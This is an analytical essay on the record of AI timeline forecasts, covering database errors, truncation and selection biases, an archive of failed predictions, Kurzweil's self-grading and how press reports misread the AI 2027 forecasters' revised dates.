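Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled the collection for the Singularity Institute by searching through writing about AI since 1950. They found 257 predictions, in a very broad sense of the word. Armstrong (2012) wrote in *AI timeline predictions*, an early report on the results, that these included even the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Others were plans for building AI or descriptions of what would follow if somebody built it. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI or for something Armstrong could treat as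 human-level AI.

Leaving out undated statements makes the early writers look more optimistic as a group than they were. Armstrong noticed that people in the early decades were quite willing to call AI impossible, while later sceptics tended to put it a century or two away. Someone who said "never" in 1960 is missing from the 95, but someone who said "in two hundred years" in 2007 is among them. (That was Armstrong himself, who had predicted AI for 2207 and no longer stood by the date when he released the data.)

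Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median response to a survey, so Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists counted the same as one journalist's guess. He also treated forecasts of superintelligence, and of machines slightly below human level, as forecasts of human-level AI. There were about as many of one as of the other, so the errors may roughly cancel in an average, but the individual dates still refer to different events.

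Armstrong had to decide whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. Vinge's 1993 forecast, which used that phrase, gives a date of 2023 if read as a deadline, but 2008 if read as a range and dated by its midpoint. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong invited readers to work out their own dates from a copy of the spreadsheet without his estimates, and advised them to settle on their rules before starting.

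### Always about twenty years away

People often joke that AI is always twenty years away. To test this, Armstrong and Sotala calculated how far ahead each forecast placed AI. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 (36%) placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). The rest were widely spread, and seven gave dates after 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala considered this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. The usual explanation is that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important, and will have retired before anyone can show that the forecast was wrong. Part of the peak may come from rounding, since someone who expects AI in 17 or 23 years will probably say 20.

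Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, offers an explanation that involves no self-interest. Someone with no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that ten years is the soonest reasonable answer if nobody knows how to build it, but that saying more than fifty years would be overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. They therefore choose something in between, whatever year they are asked. Muehlhauser suggests checking whether people had forecast spaceflight, self-driving cars and quantum computers at similar distances. If they had, the horizon would reflect how people answer such questions more than anything about AI.

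Muehlhauser also judged from a chart of the forecasts that the median predicted date had moved about one year later with each calendar year. This is the closest match in the database to rwallace's story of a date that keeps receding, though the group of forecasters changed over time.

Forecasters who keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away aren't necessarily irrational. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable probability distributions for the arrival of AI look the same after time has passed, like the wait for a promethium atom to decay. But if forecasters had been learning much about how far away AI was, that number should have changed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* finds weak evidence of a tendency to predict AI in about twenty years, and little evidence that a bias causes it.

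### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion was that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a mistake Armstrong and Sotala made in reading their own spreadsheet, and both agreed.

The published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but it had eight for how the forecaster had arrived at a date, such as from a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, "expert authority", applied to 62 of the 95 forecasts. The label seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them.

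Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, therefore counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), did not. Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not another. Kurzweil's date hardly depended on whether he mentioned hardware, so it isn't surprising that the two groups looked alike.

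Grace had no time to classify the forecasters properly, but AI Impacts had already sorted them roughly by occupation. Armstrong used those groups to redo the comparison.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, with AGI researchers twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years and about a third as likely to put it more than 75 years away. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The preference also looks weaker than it did in 2012, because this 15-year window contains 36% of forecasts, the same share as the earlier ten-year window.

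Correcting the mistake does not show that experts forecast AI well. Gaps of fifty years between expert forecasts were common, so many of them must be wrong by decades. Armstrong and Sotala also cited research on expertise, which finds that people judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and someone predicting the arrival of human-level AI can do neither. These arguments don't depend on the misread column. They are reasons to distrust any single date, though the average of many could still be informative.

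### Sixty-five entries and two dates

AI Impacts had edited the database before Grace reported the mistake. It removed duplicates, survey results, forecasts that did not seem to be about general AI, and some entries that appeared to come from a biased search. If the same person had made two forecasts less than ten years apart, it kept only one. It also added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. The edited database had 65 entries. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, while the mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

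AI Impacts also replaced his single date with its own two, the "minimum probable year" (AI more likely than not) and the "maximum improbable year" (less likely than not). If someone says that AI will arrive in about 2045, both are 2045. (The names are easy to confuse, and the caption to a chart that Muehlhauser reprinted has them the wrong way round.)

The median minimum probable year is 2037 and the median maximum improbable year is 2033. A few very distant forecasts raise both means to 2067. A minimum probable year can be much later than when the forecaster expected AI, as with the forecast of AI before the year 3000, so these dates are upper limits on when people considered AI more likely than not.

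### What the forecasts made before 2000 look like

The table gives the median minimum probable year for forecasts made before 2000 and for later ones.

| Group | Entries before 2000 | Median | Entries from 2000 on | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 0 | None | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 7 | 1988 | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 8 | 2031 | 6 | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 2036 | 6 | 2101 |
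| All | 18 | 2024 | 41 | 2042 |

The overall median of 2024 contradicts the idea that people generally expected AI by 2000, but the AI researchers' median of 1988 seems to support it. Both figures come from very few people. The median of seven dates is the fourth in order, so 1988 is a single entry's date, and at least four of the seven researchers gave that year or an earlier one. These researchers are some of the famous optimists, and they did expect AI before 2000, but four people are too few to represent the field.

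The 43-year gap between the researchers and the futurists is also misleading. The researchers in this group made most of their forecasts very early, while Muehlhauser's grouping puts most of the futurists in the 1990s. If everyone always said "in thirty years", a researcher writing in 1960 would give 1990 and an equally optimistic futurist writing in 1995 would give 2025. The overall median depends on how many forecasts the compiler found from each group. A few more statements from the 1960s would make it earlier without any change in what people had believed.

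It is fairer to compare horizons, meaning how many years away forecasters expected AI to be. AI Impacts found that the share expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between forecasters writing before 2000 and those writing later. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. With only 18 early entries and 41 later ones, the gap would have to reach about 38 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Early and late forecasters could therefore have differed considerably without the difference being detectable in this database.

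The six forecasts made before 1980 do stand out. All six have horizons below the database's median of 30 years. By definition, about half of all horizons fall below the median, so if these six were ordinary forecasts, the chance of this would be

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

This calculation treats the six as independent, like six tosses of a coin. They probably weren't, because the founders of AI knew each other's views. When Minsky gave his optimistic forecast in 1961, he added that he thought Simon and his colleagues agreed. The 1.6% figure is also valid only if nobody chose the cutoff after seeing where the short horizons were. AI Impacts says it chose the year 2000 as a dividing line without consciously looking at the data, but it doesn't say the same about 1980.

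The six forecasts are still decent evidence that the people who published dates in those years were unusually optimistic, but they are a poor guide to what everyone else in the field thought. About two fifths of the scientists in Michie's poll put human-level AI more than fifty years away.

A reader of Armstrong's first report redrew his chart so that all forecasts for the same year fell on one line. To this reader, the early forecasts seemed to follow a "robots by 2000" pattern, and hardly anyone had ever predicted 2006. Another reader warned that clusters in so few points often disappear when someone collects new data. Turing's and Good's dated forecasts fit the "robots by 2000" pattern, but the two men were predicting very different machines.

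### Why failed forecasts have short horizons

Armstrong and Sotala also looked separately at the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, most of them from before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. These failed forecasts had horizons similar to those of the other forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasters were "not unlikely" to be making the same errors, but they overlooked truncation, the selection effect of counting only forecasts whose date has passed.

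Suppose that people made forecasts in 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990, and that in each of those years equal shares of them predicted human-level AI in 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. It has not arrived by the end of 2000, when somebody collects the forecasts that have failed.

| Year of forecast | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
| 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 (open) |
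| 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 (open) | 2020 (open) |
| 1990 | 2000 | 2010 (open) | 2020 (open) | 2030 (open) |

The average horizon of all sixteen forecasts is 25 years. Ten of them are due by the end of 2000, and their average is

(4 × 10 + 3 × 20 + 2 × 30 + 1 × 40) / 10 = 20 years

The six open forecasts have an average horizon of about 33 years. Someone who saw only the failed forecasts would find four times as many ten-year forecasts as forty-year ones, although people had made equal numbers of each.

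The same thing happens with other numbers. A forecast with a horizon of h years can be due by year T only if somebody made it by year T − h. If the mix of horizons stays constant, then

share of failures with horizon h ∝ share of all forecasts with horizon h × number of forecasts made by year T − h

The last term shrinks as h grows, so the failed forecasts always skew towards short horizons. The effect is stronger when most of the forecasts are recent, as in this database.

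Truncation also makes the failure rate meaningless. All ten forecasts due by 2000 had to fail because AI had not arrived by then. They would have failed whether AI arrived in 2010, the date given in three of the open forecasts, or never arrived.

Armstrong and Sotala's inference can now be tested. If forecasters' habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts should have looked shorter than the whole collection. If the two look alike, recent forecasters must have been using shorter horizons than earlier ones. Suppose, for instance, that people in the example make sixteen more forecasts in 2000. For all 32 to have the same average as the failures, 20 years, the new ones would have to average only 15:

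(16 × 25 + 16 × 15) / 32 = 20

The resemblance would then show that something had changed, although Armstrong and Sotala took it as a sign that nothing had. AI Impacts made this objection using a similar example with three horizons. It added that truncation would matter little if the forecasts had been made a century apart, because the predicted dates of nearly all the old ones would have passed. In the real database, both the horizons and the gaps between forecasts are typically about twenty years.

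Armstrong had noticed one difference, the lack of very long horizons among the failures. He attributed it to the database's older forecasts, since before the 1990s nobody had given a horizon of more than fifty years. That explains why forecasts of a century or more are missing from the failures, but truncation also removes much shorter ones. A thirty-year forecast made after 1982 could not yet have failed in 2012.

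The objection shows that the inference is invalid, but not that recent forecasters had changed their habits. If 36% of fifteen forecasts fall within some range, the 95% margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way, so two graphs could look alike by chance. The six earliest forecasts also had short horizons, whereas AI Impacts' argument would lead one to expect long ones. Fifteen failures are probably too few to support either conclusion.

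A sounder method is to group forecasts by when people made them, whether or not the predicted date has passed. AI Impacts' comparison of forecasts made before and after 2000 did this and found similar horizons. If the earlier methods were bad, that similarity counts somewhat against the later ones. The earlier forecasts have done worse since 2012. Their median date of 2024 has now passed, so at least nine of the eighteen were too early, and the others cannot be scored yet.

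### Who made the forecasts

Muehlhauser, who helped commission the original database, later sorted the 65 forecasts in the edited version by who had made them. He found that about 70% came from three groups.

- Five were forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, many of them on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists.
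- Twenty-three came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist writer, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

These add up to 46, which is 71% of 65. Muehlhauser lists 29 others, which would bring the total to 75, so he probably meant 19.

Forecasts from people in the same group are not independent. The futurists read and answered each other's messages, as Yudkowsky and Clemmensen did, and many would have known 2035 as the usual date for the singularity. Eighteen forecasts from such a group therefore contain less information than eighteen from independent forecasters.

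Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Their answers make up more than a third of a database that people use to study public predictions since 1950, but they resemble a small survey because Kruel asked everyone roughly the same questions within about two years.

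The three entries by Moravec and Waltz are the only ones from 1971 to 1992, so about a third of the period has less than 5% of the forecasts. A trend line through the database mostly connects forecasts by a few scientists of the 1960s with forecasts made after the early 1990s, and it can't show when or why expectations changed in between.

The search may explain some of this. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for the search. The institute had also created LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder Yudkowsky had been active on the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with more contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of forecasts. MIRI warned that people who thought AI was imminent were probably more likely to make the public predictions in the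 database.

Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts missing from the database and expected that further reading would turn up many more. He also found that much of the database relied on secondary sources, which often differed from the originals when he checked them. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the forecasts collected so far.

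## A 2026 archive of failed predictions, and lists of hits

Wang and Potter searched for AI forecasts of every kind, while Patrick Grady set out to collect the wrong ones. The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* credits Grady with the collection, which is on the website Boys Who Cried AI. The collection's records have labels such as AGIRecord and SuperintelligenceRecord, so the entries with those labels for Simon, Good, Minsky and Moravec all come from it.

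### What the archive collects

Grady describes the archive's purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication" and argues that public forecasts affect research funding, policy and people's expectations. The site's name, an allusion to the boy who cried wolf, is less neutral. But the archive includes reasons for its verdicts, and Grady invites corrections to quotations that are misattributed or out of context.

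Boys Who Cried AI's *Methodology & scope* sets four conditions for an entry:

1. The forecaster is a researcher, executive or public intellectual who had an identifiable role in AI at the time.
2. The forecast names a specific year or a short window.
3. The quotation has a primary source or a widely cited secondary one.
4. The date has passed, or the forecast is prominent enough to record while it is still open.

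The archive covers forecasts that human-level or greater AI will arrive, and forecasts that give a date for severe effects on jobs or society. Sceptics' mistakes mostly fall outside this scope. For example, Luu's article *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* examines Zitron, a critic of the AI industry who described technology companies, naming Google first, as a dying ecosystem. Revenue at Google's parent company then rose from $307 billion in 2023 to $403 billion in 2025.

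In October 2026 the archive had 34 entries, three fewer than in July. It marked 20 as closed, meaning the forecast had failed, and 14 as open. Including open forecasts reduces the effect of truncation. The median horizon is ten years for the closed entries and five for the open ones, whereas truncation alone would give the closed entries the shorter horizons. Thirteen of the 14 open forecasts date from 2018 or later, and most of them name a year soon after they were made.

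Ten of the archive's entries date from before 2000. Only one, Good's 1965 forecast, has 2000 as its predicted year. The next closest is Minsky's "generation", which is listed as 1997. The archive therefore has very little support for the claim that AI was predicted for 2000, even though a collection of failed forecasts is the most likely place to find it.

Eight people appear more than once and account for 17 of the 34 entries. Elon Musk has three, and Simon, Minsky, Yudkowsky, Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have two each. The number of failures on such a list therefore depends partly on whether the compiler counts statements or people. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), another online list, has 44 misses by 30 people when it counts every statement. A version with one miss per person has 23. (The two versions must also differ in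 some other way, since 30 people would otherwise give 30 misses.)

### Four entries checked against the originals

| Entry | The archive's dates | The original |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, "any work" | Made 1965, due 1985 | Made 1960, due 1980 |
| Minsky, "generation" | Made 1967, due 1997 | Gives no number of years |
| Minsky in *Life* | Made 1970, due 1978 | A reporter's quotation, which Minsky denied |
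| Vinge | Made 1993, due 2023 | 2023, but "surprised" only if after 2030 |

The wrong date for Simon also leads Boys Who Cried AI to say, mistakenly, that the second AI winter was under way by 1985. The expert systems boom was near its height then. Muehlhauser quotes a history in which Nils Nilsson calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes".

The archive uses 1997 because people commonly read a generation as thirty years. That is reasonable, and the entry helpfully explains it. The quotation is less careful because it joins two parts of Minsky's sentence without marking the gap. The missing words include "I am convinced", so a reader can't tell how confident he was.

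Of the four entries, the one for the *Life* quotation most needs correcting. It gives the source as an interview and does not mention that Minsky denied the quotation. The entry satisfies the archive's third rule because the quotation is widely cited, but the rule requires only that a source exist, so a quotation can meet it even if it is wrong.

Treating 2023 as the deadline for Vinge's prediction is defensible, but the archive leaves out his range of 2005 to 2030. Vinge (2010) repeated that range in notes for a conference talk, in answer to friends who had asked whether the singularity was on schedule. A fairer entry would record a miss in 2023 and keep the 2030 date open.

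When a forecaster gives a range, the archive usually uses the later end, which favors the forecaster. Minsky's deadline is eight years rather than three, and Hassabis's deadline for AGI in "five- to ten-year" time is 2034. Kevin Kelly had used the earlier end for Yudkowsky.

Other entries have worse problems than these four. One quotes Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, as predicting in 2017 that the singularity would happen within 30 years and that computers would beat people on IQ tests within one year. The archive files this under "Singularity" with a predicted arrival of 2018. Anyone who copied only the label and the year would wrongly report that Son expected the singularity by 2018 rather than by 2047.

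The entry for Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction has a similar error, because it lists 2021, which is his date for the hardware and not for the singularity. The entry for Kurzweil's 1999 book gives 2019 as the year when computers routinely pass the Turing test, but the book's date for passing it is 2029. The ellipsis in the quotation probably joins sentences about two different years.

### Do the recent verdicts hold?

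By late 2026 the best AI systems could do advanced mathematics and long programming jobs at a level few people can match. A forecast with a 2021 deadline still failed. These abilities affect how a forecast should be judged only if its deadline fell in 2026, or if the forecaster gave no clear date and the archive supplied one.

Andrew Ng's forecast is of the second kind. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The archive set a five-year deadline and marked the forecast as failed in 2021. With a ten-year deadline, that verdict would be much harder to defend, because AI now does many such tasks. Ng named no year, so under the archive's rules his forecast shouldn't be on the list.

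Mark Zuckerberg's entry expired in 2026. In 2016 he described a goal of getting "better than human level" at vision, hearing, language and general cognition within five to ten years. The archive closed the entry on the grounds that systems match or exceed people only on narrow benchmarks, which understates what they can now do with language. It probably still counts as a miss, because the goal covered all four abilities and AI still makes visual mistakes that few people would. But the miss matters less because the goal was a company target rather than a prediction.

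Both of Musk's closed entries concern 2025. In 2020 he expected AI to be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years, which plainly did not happen. In 2024 he thought AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Boys Who Cried AI closed this second record because no system had surpassed any single human "across the full range of cognitive tasks". Musk did not set that standard, but it is a fair reading of his words, and AI in 2025 did not meet it. The record is closed even though the 2029 prediction is still open.

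In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists and that deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The archive lists this as incorrect because the number of radiologists in the United States has grown. That growth counts against his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether software read scans better than radiologists by 2021. A hospital might keep its radiologists for other work, or because the law requires a doctor to sign the report. Hinton may well have been wrong, but showing that would require comparing how accurately radiologists and software read scans.

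### Kurzweil's 86%

Ray Kurzweil is known for a list of hits. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he considered fair because he had made his predictions for decades, not single years.

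Kurzweil accused some critics of selection bias, with some justification. One critic had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all the rest. Grading every prediction avoids that problem, but Kurzweil still decided what counted as a separate prediction and how much evidence was enough to call it correct.

His standards were lenient. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted this as true partly because people carried devices in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, which was true once he counted cameras and music players as computers.

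Dividing the text into predictions differently also changes the score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in another assessment of the same book, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and considered 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 102, or 94%.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Among nine volunteers who worked with him directly, 42% of grades were "true" or "weakly true". Among volunteers recruited through the site Youtopia, only 30% were. More than a tenth of the grades were "cannot decide". Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

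One of the volunteers pointed out a pair of predictions about roads. The first was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and the second was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Counting them separately gives Kurzweil a score of 50% on this pair, although the only surprising prediction was wrong.

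Easy predictions can raise a score a great deal. Suppose that a forecaster makes 20 bold predictions and gets 10% of them right, then adds 80 safe ones and gets 95% right. The overall score is

(0.10 × 20 + 0.95 × 80) / 100 = 78%

Strict grading can push a score down just as far. If predictions have three independent parts, each with a 60% chance of being right, a grader who gives credit for each part will report about 60%, while one who requires all three to be right will report about 22% (0.6³).

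A percentage therefore means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Armstrong's readers suggested comparing Kurzweil's predictions with what other people expected at the time. One remembered reading the book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies marked this way would have made a good baseline.

The score also sounded more impressive as people repeated it. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil told readers to look up "a 150-page paper" analysing his predictions, without mentioning in that answer that he had written it. He added that 78% had been correct "exactly to the year". But in 2010 he had excused his near misses by saying that the predictions were not for exact years. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis described the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", as if there were no others.

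Kurzweil's longer-range predictions did worse. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also made predictions for 2019, and volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong, according to *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

### Luu's re-scoring of futurists

Dan Luu, who writes about technology, wanted to know which methods of prediction work. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing the forecasters personally, and kept those whose predictions were old enough to judge. All of them had poor records. Luu scored Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%, and found the predictions of several others too vague or too distant to score.

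| Grader | Predictions by Kurzweil | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% |

The 7% and 86% figures grade different sets of predictions. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis's article cited, as it stood when the article appeared, so the 7% is a fair test of that article. But Wikipedia's editors chose which predictions to include, and they may have preferred striking ones. The fairest comparison is between Kurzweil's grades and those of Armstrong's volunteers, because both cover predictions for the same year from the same book. Those grades still differ by 44 percentage points.

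Luu then added people remembered as having forecast well, to compare them with the futurists. They included the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%. Luu warned that this could introduce considerable bias. Picking forecasters for their success makes high scores unsurprising, and it makes any methods they share look effective even if many unsuccessful forecasters used them too. Caplan's perfect score also came mostly from betting against other people's bad predictions, which takes good judgement but is much easier than describing the world of 2019 in advance.

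Publishing the list before anyone knows the results prevents some of these problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018, some for as late as 2050, and promised to review them every year without editing the original (Brooks 2019). The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the following year. Of the 69 graded by 2026, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The publishers still choose what to predict and grade the results, but they can't quietly drop the misses.

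### How AI 2027 became a postponed forecast

Newspapers can also distort a forecast soon after forecasters revise it. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In about January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved the date later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from *The Guardian*, opened by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence in 2034.

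AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that this compared two different statistics. The year 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. The later dates were medians, or came from running a new model with median settings. Some articles had also mistaken the new model's default result, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

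The mode and the median can be years apart even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

If no later year has a chance above 20%, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. A journalist given the mode in April and then the median in January could report a three-year delay, although the forecast had not changed.

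The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the articles implied. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. Counting from the middle of the original years, Kokotajlo's had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The forecasters accepted some of the blame, because they had not made their old medians or new modes very prominent.

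Kokotajlo's dates have also moved earlier at times. His median was around 2070 in 2018, a rough reconstruction from a 30% chance by 2040. By the end of 2022 it was 2027, and it then began to move later. Three months after publishing the new model, AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The next update shortened the forecasts slightly more.

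Grady's archive lists *AI 2027* as an open forecast with a predicted arrival of 2027. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of that year, Grady can close the record as a failure under the archive's rules, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland thought in April 2025 that AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

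## Why early and extreme forecasts are over-represented

Even an archive with accurate quotations and dates would hold an unrepresentative set of forecasts, because most forecasts are lost before anyone compiles a list. A forecast survives only if someone is interested enough in AI to form an opinion, states it publicly and gets it published, and other people then repeat and remember it. Some of these stages favour people who expect AI soon, and others favour extreme opinions of any kind.

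### Optimists join the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* assumes that people's expectations about AI depend partly on what they know and partly on unrelated things, such as their general optimism. People who think human-level AI is achievable are more likely to spend a career on it. Researchers would therefore tend to give earlier dates than other people even if their work taught them nothing about timing.

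The edited database of forecasts fits this explanation. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date from AGI researchers is 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. But AGI researchers could also give earlier dates because they know more about the subject, or because of wishful thinking about their own projects. The two medians come from only 13 and 16 people, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made their forecasts in earlier years.

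If selection did cause the whole gap, it would have skewed the AGI researchers' average more than everyone else's, because they are the smaller group. If they make up 10% of all AI researchers and the 18 years is treated as a difference between averages, the whole field's average would be about 16 years later than theirs (0.9 × 18) but only about two years earlier than everyone else's (0.1 × 18).

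This does harm mainly when some groups supply more forecasts than their size warrants. AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 forecasts since 2000, or 32%, which is probably far more than their share of the people who understand AI. Surveys have a similar problem, since about 80% of those AI Impacts has recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

The database has no AGI researchers from before 2000, so it can't show how strong this effect was in the field's early years. The effect may have been stronger then. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had "always been on the border of respectability", and people who risk their reputations on a subject probably have more faith in it than most.

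### Who speaks up

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive. Most early AI scientists may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but less motivated to write about the topic.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* suggests several reasons for such a difference. One is that people are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't believe it works. This favours both very early and very late dates, because either can surprise readers.

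Concern about the consequences of human-level AI gives people a reason to publish a forecast only if they expect it soon. Someone who expects it in ten years has good reason to warn people or plan for it now, while someone who expects it in a hundred years can leave the subject to others, and publishers are probably less interested in a book about it.

The topic of a book can also exclude later dates. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. If we take the middle of each decade, all ten expected dates average 2050, but the five that appear in the books average 2025. A compiler who copied every published date correctly would therefore get an average 25 years too early, even though nobody exaggerated.

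Forecasts of human-level AI by 2000 may be over-represented because the year was such a popular subject. Kahn and Wiener wrote a book about it, and Gordon and Helmer's report included a sketch of the world in 2000. A writer who expected human-level AI in 2030 would have had no reason to mention it in either work.

Optimists could also have had reasons to keep quiet, at least by the 1970s. At the 1972 meeting at Lake Como, AI researchers said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their work on society. Powell (2023) argues that this was disingenuous and that they had funding to protect. A researcher who wanted to put off that discussion would have been unwise to publish an early date for human-level AI.

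### Kapor's half of the bet

Compilers can omit a sceptic's forecast even when it is in print. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) explains that Kurzweil maintains one will and Kapor believes none will. The official record, Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), lists Kapor as the "predictor" and Kurzweil as the "challenger", and the prediction is that no computer will have passed by 2029. The database of AI forecasts originally included Kurzweil's side of the bet but not Kapor's.

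Compilers can easily make this mistake because a list of arrival dates has no obvious place for a forecast like "not by 2029" unless they record two dates for each forecast, as AI Impacts later did.

Leaving out reverse predictions can also make the recorded date depend on the question. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 40 expect AI by 2030 and 70 expect it by 2060. If an interviewer asks about 2030 and a compiler records only those who say yes, the list gains 40 forecasts for 2030. If the interviewer asks about 2060 instead, the list gains 70 forecasts for 2060. The database had several 70-year entries that apparently arose this way, from a group who chose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never".

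### Confident experts get more attention

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasting, in which about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and others made some 28,000 forecasts, mostly about politics and the economy. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing. The worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea and were unusually confident, while the better ones drew on many sources and often said "maybe".

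CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the more famous experts in Tetlock's study made worse forecasts. It overstates the result by calling fame the only consistent difference he found, since Gardner and Tetlock say that style of thinking also separated good forecasters from bad. The two findings are compatible because style of thinking can affect who becomes famous. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock describes a television producer choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who thinks that little will probably change. The producer picks the first, and choices like this make confident experts better known.

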